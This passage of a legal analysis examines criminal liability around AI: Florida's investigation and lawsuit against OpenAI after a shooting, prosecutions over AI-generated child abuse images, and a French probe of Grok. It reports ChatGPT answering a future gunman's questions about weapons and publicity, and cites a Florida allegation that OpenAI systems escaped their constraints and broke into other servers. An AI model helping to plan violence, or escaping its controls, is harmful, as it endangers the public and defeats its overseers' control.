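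The subpoena also asks for the rules on cooperating with police and on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime". These could identify who had the power to call the police and how serious a threat had to be. Such people can matter a great deal. Before a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and employees considered alerting the police before the company decided against it, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Michigan Public summarises. Those employees knew something specific. Uthmeier has said that Ikner's conversation should have raised a red flag, which is a complaint about what OpenAI missed, and does not show that an employee read it. (Whether the company had a legal duty to warn anyone is a separate question.)

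Where a policy changed, OpenAI must give the date, so investigators can match each version to the messages Ikner exchanged while it applied. The period covered extends to a year after the shooting, so it includes any improvements OpenAI made in that time. Florida's evidence code generally bars the use of later safety measures to prove earlier fault, but if OpenAI denied that a safeguard had been feasible, prosecutors could use them to show that it was.

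The subpoena calls for organisation charts of OpenAI's executives, directors, department heads and senior managers as of 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025. The last date is the day of the shooting, so that chart shows who was responsible at the time. Between the first two dates, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, and lost several senior people, including the leaders of a team working on long-term safety. Comparing the charts would show prosecutors who may have made a decision and then left. But the charts could miss people, such as a manager who joined in April 2024 and left that September.

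OpenAI must list every employee who worked on ChatGPT during the same period, with titles and departments. Investigators can use the list to decide whom to interview, though it proves nothing about guilt. Former employees may be more willing to talk than current ones.

Finally, the subpoena covers OpenAI's public statements about the shooting. Anyone could collect most of these, but getting them from OpenAI establishes the company's official account. If an internal record later showed that somebody had seen Ikner's messages before the attack, prosecutors could compare it with that account.

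Surprisingly, the published list omits the safety record of Ikner's account (any automatic flags and the name of anyone who reviewed them), executives' emails, and tests of how ChatGPT answered questions about mass shootings. The prosecutors may already have obtained the account data through the murder case. But policies and charts mostly show what people should have known. Investigators usually need a message that a person sent or received to prove what that person did know.

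### If it were a person

Uthmeier justified the investigation by saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He said the bot would in that case be charged as "a principal in first-degree murder".

The term "principal" comes from section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. Anyone who commits an offence, or who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" it, is a principal in the first degree if the offence is committed or attempted. The law punishes a person who aids or counsels an offence like the person who carries it out, even if the first person was not at the scene.

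The section does not mention a state of mind, but Florida's courts require one. Under the standard jury instruction, the helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and must have done or said something that was intended to help and did help. In *Staten v. State*, a 1988 case about a getaway driver, the Florida Supreme Court likewise required that the helper intend the crime. Knowing that somebody is about to commit a crime is not enough by itself. Florida is therefore among the legal systems that require purpose from an accomplice.

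Uthmeier's comparison holds up on the conduct element. "Counsels" plainly covers advice, whether typed or spoken. The advice need not have been decisive, so it would not matter that the gunman could have managed without it. A person who helped Ikner by sending him those replies would have done what the section forbids.

The mental element is different, because comparing ChatGPT to a person adds a mind that could form intent. If a friend had answered Ikner's questions by text message, a jury would consider what the friend had read and his willingness to go on answering, and decide whether he wanted the shooting to happen. He might say that he thought Ikner was writing a crime novel. A gun shop assistant who heard only the question about the Glock would almost certainly be innocent. So even a person would not automatically face a murder charge for these replies, and the state would have to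 prove intent from the surrounding circumstances. With ChatGPT, there is nobody whose conduct could support that inference. The law does not recognise intent in a model, and OpenAI's employees, whose intent could count under the rules of corporate attribution, were not in the conversation.

Prosecutors could look for intent at the time OpenAI designed and released the product, but they would need to show that an employee consciously intended users to commit murder with it. Nobody has alleged that. Uthmeier told reporters he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people must answer for it if they "knew that this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and put profit first. That describes recklessness, which cannot make someone a principal to first-degree murder.

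### Manslaughter as an alternative

Recklessness could instead support a manslaughter charge. Florida's manslaughter law covers a death caused by "culpable negligence". The standard jury instruction defines this as consciously following a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The conduct must also show "utter disregard for the safety of others". The civil complaint uses similar wording, accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". This may be a coincidence, since the state also sued for gross negligence, but manslaughter is the charge that best fits what Uthmeier says he is looking for.

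American juries have convicted people of manslaughter over a shooting they did not want. In 2024 separate juries found James and Jennifer Crumbley, whose 15-year-old son had killed four students at a Michigan high school, guilty of involuntary manslaughter. They had given him access to a gun and left him at school on the morning of the shooting after staff showed them his violent drawing. A Michigan appeal court had ruled that a jury could find his decision to shoot reasonably foreseeable, so that decision did not break the chain of causation.

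The Crumbleys are a better comparison for OpenAI than a murderer's accomplice, but they had a specific warning about their son that morning. OpenAI's managers knew in general terms that some of several hundred million users would be dangerous, much as a carmaker knows that some drivers will kill people. That is unlikely to be enough. A prosecutor would want narrower evidence, such as test results showing that ChatGPT kept helping users who had come close to announcing an attack, and proof that a manager read those results and released the model unchanged.

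New York has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, which covers a person who helps somebody while believing that person probably intends to commit a crime, even if the helper does not want it to happen. Florida has no general equivalent. Such a law would suit a human who gave the same help as ChatGPT better than a murder charge would, but prosecutors would still have to find someone at OpenAI who believed the gunman probably intended to commit a crime.

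### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies any responsibility. Kate Waters, a spokeswoman, called the shooting a tragedy. She said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" with information available across public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She described it as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

The defence that the information was public does not defeat the conduct element, because someone who looks up a guard's published timetable for a burglar is guilty if he wants the burglary to succeed. The defence does help with intent. If ChatGPT would tell any hunter or new gun owner how a Glock works, the answer is little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted. It is weaker for the reply about national coverage. Each fact in that reply may be public, but ChatGPT combined them into an account of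 which victims and places attract attention, for a user who had asked how many deaths it would take.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on encouragement so far. None of the replies that Florida quotes urges Ikner to do anything, unlike the last message to Zane Shamblin. Uthmeier argues that encouragement is beside the point. "It aids them even if they are pursuing violence," he said, according to Ocala Gazette's *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*. He reads the principal statute correctly, because "aids" and "abets" are alternatives, but his argument leaves out the intent requirement.

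OpenAI also points to its cooperation. It says that after learning of the shooting it identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police without waiting to be asked. This is good evidence that the company was not hiding its part, but it reveals little about the months before. Finding the account was far easier after the shooting, when OpenAI could search for a named suspect instead of having to pick one dangerous person out of hundreds of millions. OpenAI has said separately that it could not have known the gunman's plans, and it could raise the same free-speech defence as Character.AI.

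### Section 230 and state crimes

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Under its main sentence, no provider of an interactive computer service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. After the chat records came out, the Florida congressman Jimmy Patronis called for Section 230's repeal, according to WPTV.

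Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal statutes, but it bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, including criminal law. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against the people who ran Backpage, a classified advertising site, because users had written the advertisements. Congress responded in 2018 with an exception for certain state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, which would not help Florida here.

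Florida must therefore show that OpenAI would be liable for its own information and not for someone else's. The section defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. OpenAI trained the model that composed the answers to Ikner's questions. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond choosing or organising other people's content and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have also said that the section does not cover generative AI.

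The contrary argument is that a language model resembles a search engine, because it recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. This argument is strongest when ChatGPT copies a passage from a web page. If ChatGPT had quoted the university's own page on events at the union, OpenAI might have a fair claim to protection for that passage. The argument is hard to reconcile with the words "in whole or in part" when the model composed the answer. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but Section 230 probably does not protect the replies that Florida quotes.

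OpenAI would have a stronger claim to legal protection against a charge based on its failure to act on Ikner's messages, because Ikner wrote those. Courts have often protected websites that failed to notice or remove users' threats. But some have let claims go ahead when the alleged fault was a failure to warn, so the protection is not certain.

### The civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. The ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability and breaches of consumer-protection law, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Florida, like the families in their suits, does not have to prove a criminal state of mind.

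The complaint devotes only a few paragraphs to the shooting. Much of the rest concerns children, dependence on the chatbot, and advertising that allegedly overstated its reliability. The complaint also uses criminal language loosely, alleging that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" because of OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. Under Florida law, carelessness cannot make someone an accomplice. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* includes an allegation more relevant to a prosecutor, that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If such warnings exist and were about violence, they are the sort of evidence a manslaughter charge would need.

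The two cases can interfere with each other. While the criminal investigation is open, Altman could refuse to answer questions in the civil case because his answers might incriminate him. OpenAI could not, because companies do not have that right.

OpenAI and Florida spent the suit's first summer disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI wanted a federal court, and Florida called its arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's' *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, holding that relying on a breach of federal law did not turn state consumer claims into federal ones, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported.

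### A bill to charge the company

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law to make companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), he said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation that designed and trained it can. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and, in some cases, suspension of the business. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reported that he planned the proposal for the legislative session starting in March.

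His office had not drafted the text, and nobody has said what a company would have to know or intend to be liable, which is the most important part. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that liability would reach the owners and distributors of an AI product involved in a crime, as well as whoever controls it. It also reports that the main targets would be companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The difference between distribution and control matters because a small firm that puts OpenAI's model into its customer-service page is a distributor but may have no say over how the model answers questions about guns.

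The drafters cannot simply copy the accomplice rule either. A chatbot cannot consciously intend a crime, so a law that punished companies whenever their chatbots "aid or abet" in the existing sense would never apply. The drafters would have to describe the forbidden output itself and decide what the company must have known about it. A law that required no knowledge at all would be open to constitutional challenge. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the local law did not require that he know what was in it, and a chatbot company is in a similar position with its millions of conversations. A recklessness requirement, like the one in the GUARD Act, would be safer but harder to meet in a case like Ikner's.

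Any new offence the legislature creates cannot apply to a shooting in 2025, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The proposal also suggests some doubt about whether existing law covers OpenAI, since Florida would have less need of a new offence if the principal statute clearly did.

### The injunction request and the state of the investigation

Three weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court in the civil case for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He also sought limits on how ChatGPT operates in Florida, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney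 General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

An order from a Florida circuit court to stop developing models would be extraordinary, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The argument for it also conflicts somewhat with the criminal investigation. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology. A company that does not know what its systems are doing may well need a court's supervision, but its ignorance makes it harder to prove that anyone there knowingly helped a gunman. Prosecutors could try to reconcile the two positions by arguing that it is reckless to release a product one cannot control.

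The criminal investigation was still open in September. In April, Uthmeier had widened it to the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, whose suspected killer allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot. The timing of those questions matters because advice given after a killing cannot have helped to cause it. Such advice could at most support a charge of helping an offender to escape, which requires its own intent. On 8 September, Uthmeier said that investigators were examining what executives knew and what they intended by certain designs, and that he expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, but he announced no charges (FOX 13, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*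 (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges as possible at the end of that month.

Uthmeier, whom the governor had appointed, was also running for election that November. That is a reason to give more weight to what his prosecutors file in court than to what he says at press conferences, though it does not make the investigation improper.

Ikner's trial has been moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and his lawyers are working on evidence about his mental state, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). Florida has no time limit for prosecuting a felony that caused a death, so Uthmeier's office can wait to see how a jury responds to the chat log before deciding whether to charge anyone at OpenAI.

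## Abuse images made on request: prosecuting the user

Florida's prosecutors are looking for someone at OpenAI whose state of mind could make ChatGPT's replies a crime. Prosecutors seldom have that problem when someone asks an image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the user typed a description of the picture they wanted. The leading American case is against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The appeal was about whether the government may punish him for keeping such pictures at home when they show no real child.

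### How the images reached the police

In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported a user to the CyberTipline, the American channel for reporting child sexual exploitation, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The user had sent a minor's account what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images, according to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). In the same conversation he explained that he made them by typing requests into Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures. The Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, reported from court documents in 2024 that the recipient was a 15-year-old boy and that the user had also written about wanting to assault boys.

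Investigators connected the account to Anderegg, whose CV mentioned AI models, and searched his home and devices. They say he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and made hundreds of realistic images of young children in sexual poses or acts, but no jury has heard the case.

Because the program ran on the laptop, no company saw the requests or could have reported them. Anderegg was noticed because he allegedly sent the images through Instagram. Someone who made the same images and showed them to nobody would probably have gone unnoticed.

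In May 2024 a federal grand jury charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring obscene material to a child under 16, and possessing at least one such image. Together the charges carried a minimum of five years in prison and a maximum of 70.

### Why it matters whether the child exists

American law punishes sexual images of children either as CSAM or as obscenity, and the constitutional limits differ. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that states may ban CSAM even if it is not obscene, because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court let states punish people for having such images at home.

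Material is obscene if, taken as a whole, the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Selling it is a crime, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing it at home.

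In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, even if no real child was involved. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because CSAM is excluded from free-speech protection on the grounds that real children are abused to make it. A year later Congress passed 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which prosecutors used against Anderegg. It covers drawings and computer images, even of minors who do not exist, but the image must be obscene.

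Images of identifiable children are treated differently. The 1996 law also banned "morphed" pictures, which are innocent photographs of real children altered to make them sexual. The Court left that ban alone in 2002, noting that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children", and federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it. Someone who uses AI to put an identifiable child into an abuse image can therefore be convicted without proof of obscenity, and *Stanley* is unlikely to be a defence. In Anderegg's case the government conceded that the charged images showed no actual child.

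### The ruling on private possession

In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The judges rejected two arguments that *Stanley* did not apply (the full opinion is reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Prosecutors pointed out that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the program, but the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene images of adults. The judges answered that the 1969 decision depended on the films being in a private home, not on what they showed.

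The government then argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make real cases hard to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a stronger link between invented images and actual abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. One official study reported that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct, which does not show whether the images caused any of it.

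In 2002 the Supreme Court reasoned that if invented images were as convincing as real ones, they would drive the real ones off the market, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children. This part of its reasoning now looks weak. Convincing substitutes exist, yet NCMEC still labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, most of them presumably of real children. The substitutes are recent, though, and in any case a lower court could not have overruled the Supreme Court on this ground.

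Judge Lee, joined by one of his two colleagues, wrote separately to say that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. He also suggested, though the government had not, that demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones as training material. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. His argument is more convincing for models that offenders train themselves than for a general model whose makers collected abuse images by accident. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Britain's hotline for such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

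The effect on prosecutions is smaller than the headlines suggested. Anderegg still faces the production, distribution and transfer charges, and production alone carries at least five years in prison. Almost anyone who possesses AI images he made can be charged with making them, and someone who downloaded them can be charged with receiving them. The Eighth Circuit upheld such a conviction over anime pictures in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether or not the children are real. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

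The result is still odd, because a man may legally keep an obscene image that he committed a crime by making. Anderegg can challenge the production charge on appeal if a jury convicts him. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law for generative AI. The government had until 23 November to ask for review, unless it obtained an extension, and no request has been reported.

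### The prompt as evidence

An image generator is a tool, so the user produces the picture, and his own words, saved on his computer, often show his state of mind. Investigators say Anderegg refined his requests to get the pictures he wanted, and he allegedly described the process to a boy.

A single vague request proves little, since the program might have returned something the user did not want. A long series of corrections, followed by a folder of saved results, is very hard to explain innocently. The defence is then left to argue, for example, that somebody else was using the laptop. If the suspect used a commercial service, the company may also hold its own copy of the requests, which the suspect cannot delete.

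### Hugh Nelson and the British offence

Since 1994, English law on child abuse images has covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs however they were made. Possessing one is a crime even at home, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists or that the picture is obscene. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) attributes the contrast with US law to a constitutional structure that Britain does not share.

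Hugh Nelson, a 27-year-old from Bolton, used AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. Some customers sent him pictures of children they knew. Police caught him after he offered an undercover officer a new character for £80. Bolton Crown Court sentenced him to 18 years in prison in October 2024, but he had also admitted encouraging the rape of a child, so this is a poor guide to the sentence he would have received for the images alone. In the United States, his pictures of real children would probably have counted as morphed images, so *Stanley* would have given him little protection.

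Nelson could be prosecuted for the pictures but not for owning a program designed to make them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 fills that gap by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented or connived are guilty too.

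A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if he proves that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Other defences cover police work, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. The government's factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and the words "made or adapted for use" support that, because a general image generator is not built to make abuse images. It is less clear whether the wording covers an app whose owner sells it for undressing adults in photographs but knows that people use it on photographs of schoolgirls.

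Safety testers who check whether a model will produce abuse images risk making one, which is itself a crime. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to test models and to possess illegal generators for that purpose. This power does not protect researchers who lack authorisation.

The offence was not in force in the version of the Act dated 25 August 2026, and under section 255 ministers decide when it starts. Until they set a date, police who find such a generator must rely on the images and on older offences. One of those offences, possessing a manual for abusing children, did not cover AI images until the same Act amended it.

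### When the user did not ask

Suppose a mother uploads a photograph of her daughter, asks for a birthday card, and gets back a sexualised picture of the child. In 2002 the English Court of Appeal held that a person makes an indecent image only if they act deliberately, knowing that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. The mother therefore did not make the image in the criminal sense. Under American law she did not "knowingly" produce it either.

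The user's legal position changes once she has seen the image, as the Swiss artists' position did once they had opened the parcel of ecstasy. If she keeps the image without a good reason, she may be committing an offence, and if she forwards it to a friend as a warning, she may be distributing it. Section 1466A gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. Reporting an image is better than destroying it, because the police can then ask the company what its system did and how often.

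The company has the same answer that Character.AI had about R's messages, and each complaint weakens it. French prosecutors are examining how far that answer applies to images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

Ambiguous requests are common. A user may ask for a young adult and get an image of someone who looks 14. In England an image counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, so a user who keeps it risks prosecution whatever he typed. Some apps need no written request. The user just uploads a photograph and presses a button. Investigators must then infer intent from the choice of photograph and the app's advertised purpose, which is usually enough when that purpose is to remove clothes.

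In many such cases the suspect is also a child. NCMEC reports that the users of these apps are often the victims' classmates. A boy who made such a picture may have had all the intent a prosecutor needs to prove, but most people would still think a long prison sentence was wrong for a 14-year-old.

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, gives prosecutors a lesser charge. It punishes anyone who knowingly publishes intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI forgeries, with up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. When the person shown is a minor, the publisher must intend to humiliate or harass the child or to gratify sexual desire, and the Act covers some nude images that are not explicit enough to be CSAM. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act would not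 apply to Anderegg's case, because it requires a real person and publication.

### From the provider to the police

American companies must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to look for it. Large platforms look anyway, mostly by hash matching, in which software reduces each file to a short string of characters and compares it with the strings of known abuse images (described in *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, E.D. Wis.). This method recognises known images but misses newly generated ones. Companies have to find those by other means, such as software that classifies images by their content or complaints from users.

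NCMEC's staff and software then label the images, try to locate the user or the child, and pass the report on. American reports go to the same task forces that took the call from R's mother, or to federal agencies. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that 77 per cent of that year's 21.3 million reports concerned users outside the United States, so most go to foreign police. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 as urgent.

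The report calls a submission a "referral" if it contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, the images and a possible location. It calls the rest "informational", a category that included more than 4.5 million reports in 2025. More than half of the reports from Character.AI's owner, xAI and the image company Invoke AI lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence had happened, although NCMEC says xAI's reports improved in early 2026. Police can ask the company for more information, and the company must keep the reported material for a year.

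Defendants sometimes challenge the search that led a company to report them. Adam Blocker argued that Dropbox had searched his files on the government's behalf before reporting him. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), the judges were sceptical of this argument and decided the case on the narrower ground that he had accepted terms of service allowing the search.

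Britain now has its own reporting channel. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes rules that require certain platforms to register with the agency and report any abuse material they detect that has not already been reported.

### What the AI figures count

Reports to the CyberTipline that involve generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It would be a mistake to read this as 1.5 million AI-made abuse images, or even as 1.5 million suspects. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the breakdown for 2025:

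| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text request | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, no text request | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |
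| AI involved, but unclear how | over 133,000 |

Amazon had been checking its AI training data, much of it from the public web, against lists of known abuse images. The matches were mostly existing images already posted online. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's statement that it knew of no case in which its own models had generated CSAM, and that such checks could not supply the same detail as a consumer service. Amazon also sets its matching to over-report, which produces false positives, according to NewsX. That is a defensible choice for a company cleaning its data. But in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, questioned where the data had come from. Without an answer, police could do nothing with the reports.

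The reporting form made the confusion worse. Its one checkbox for generative AI covered old images in training data, newly made images and text requests, according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reported that nearly 80 per cent of the AI reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made CSAM.

The figures are also too low in one respect. By the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, but the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000 as such. Even the larger number is a small share of the 61.8 million files that companies submitted in 2025 alone.

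The IWF's counts are smaller but more reliable, because its analysts assess each image. It found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The number of AI videos it found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. These counts depend partly on where the analysts search, but changes in searching alone are unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

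### Deciding whether the child is real

Investigators first check the image against databases of known material. A match to an identified victim usually establishes that the image shows a real child. If there is no match, they look at where the file came from. A laptop with an image generator, saved requests and forty near-identical versions of one picture suggests that the image is synthetic. Camera data, or a series of pictures taken in the same room over several months, suggests a real child. Investigators may then search the background for details that could help identify the child, such as a school badge or a view from a window.

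Looking at an image is a poor way to tell whether it is AI-made. In a 2022 study by the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid, people asked to tell real faces from AI-made ones were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and a separate group that had been trained reached only 59 per cent. Image generators have improved a great deal since then.

Detection software does better, though mostly on the kinds of images it has already learned from. On fakes that had circulated online in 2024, free detectors scored 45 per cent lower on a standard measure of accuracy for images than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better but still fell short of human forensic specialists. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security bought a detector from the company Hive for abuse investigations, citing a study that had ranked it best. That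 study tested the software on art, which is quite different from compressed photographs of children.

Even a good detector would make serious mistakes at this scale. If it mistook one in fifty real images for synthetic ones, and nearly all of the files that NCMEC labelled in 2025 were real, it would have misfiled about 290,000 of them. Some would be old pictures of children whom police had already found, but others could be the first sign of ongoing abuse. Mistaking a synthetic image for a real one sends officers looking for a child who does not exist, a problem the government stressed in Anderegg's appeal. Offenders also know that the two are hard to tell apart, and some may alter real photographs to look computer-generated.

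Misjudging whether an image shows a real child can also lose an American case. A prosecutor who charges possession of real CSAM has to prove that the child is real, and since *Anderegg* there may be no lesser possession charge to fall back on in the Seventh Circuit if the images never left the suspect's home. After 2002 most federal appeals courts let juries decide whether a child is real by looking at the pictures, without an expert. That was reasonable when fakes were easy to spot, but defence lawyers now have a good reason to challenge it. In England the same mistake would seldom affect the verdict, because the charge is the same either way.

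Investigators who sort images into real and synthetic can miss a victim, because an AI-generated image may show an actual child. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

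## Grok and the French criminal investigation of X and xAI

Steven Anderegg's image generator ran on his own laptop, and police heard of him only because he allegedly sent the pictures to somebody. By contrast, at the end of 2025 any X user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the chatbot Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's public account would post the altered picture. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so one group of companies ran the system that made the images, the account that posted them and the network that spread them. That makes it harder for the group to say it only supplied a tool. Prosecutors in Paris want judges to make three of these companies formal suspects, along with Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino.

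### How many images Grok posted

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, dates the surge in requests from that day. The newspaper used an analytics company's data to count more than 4.4 million images on Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find those that showed women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

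The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and, with help from AI, classed 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's total for all images as 4.6 million, which implies about 3 million sexualised ones. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. With so few in the sample, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

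The newspaper's estimate is the safer one, because people checked some of the results and it counts only images of women. The campaign group also counted images of men and children, and treated underwear, swimwear or suggestive fluids as enough to make an image sexual. (Musk sued the group in 2023 over an earlier study of X, and a court dismissed the case.) A third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, supports the general scale. Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the newspaper's average of 200,000.

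The counts may include images that were not illegal. The researchers could not tell who had agreed to an edit, and some users presumably altered pictures of themselves. The group's sample may also count a child in a bikini as sexualised even if the image is not legally pornographic, so the number of illegal images of children is probably well below 23,000. But the counts leave out everything that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

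### From an algorithm complaint to a police search

The French investigation began almost a year before the flood of images and initially concerned a different subject. On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry into X's recommendation algorithm, the software that decides which posts users see. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes two complaints that led to the inquiry. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament who thought Musk was interfering with the platform, and the other from a cybersecurity director in the French public service.

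In July 2025, according to X, the authorities asked for access to its algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts. X refused, called the investigation politically motivated and questioned the motives of the researchers it expected to examine the algorithm. X had some reason to withhold the data, since nearly all of those users were suspected of nothing. Its refusal to show the algorithm is harder to defend, because investigators could hardly determine whether somebody had rigged the algorithm without examining it.

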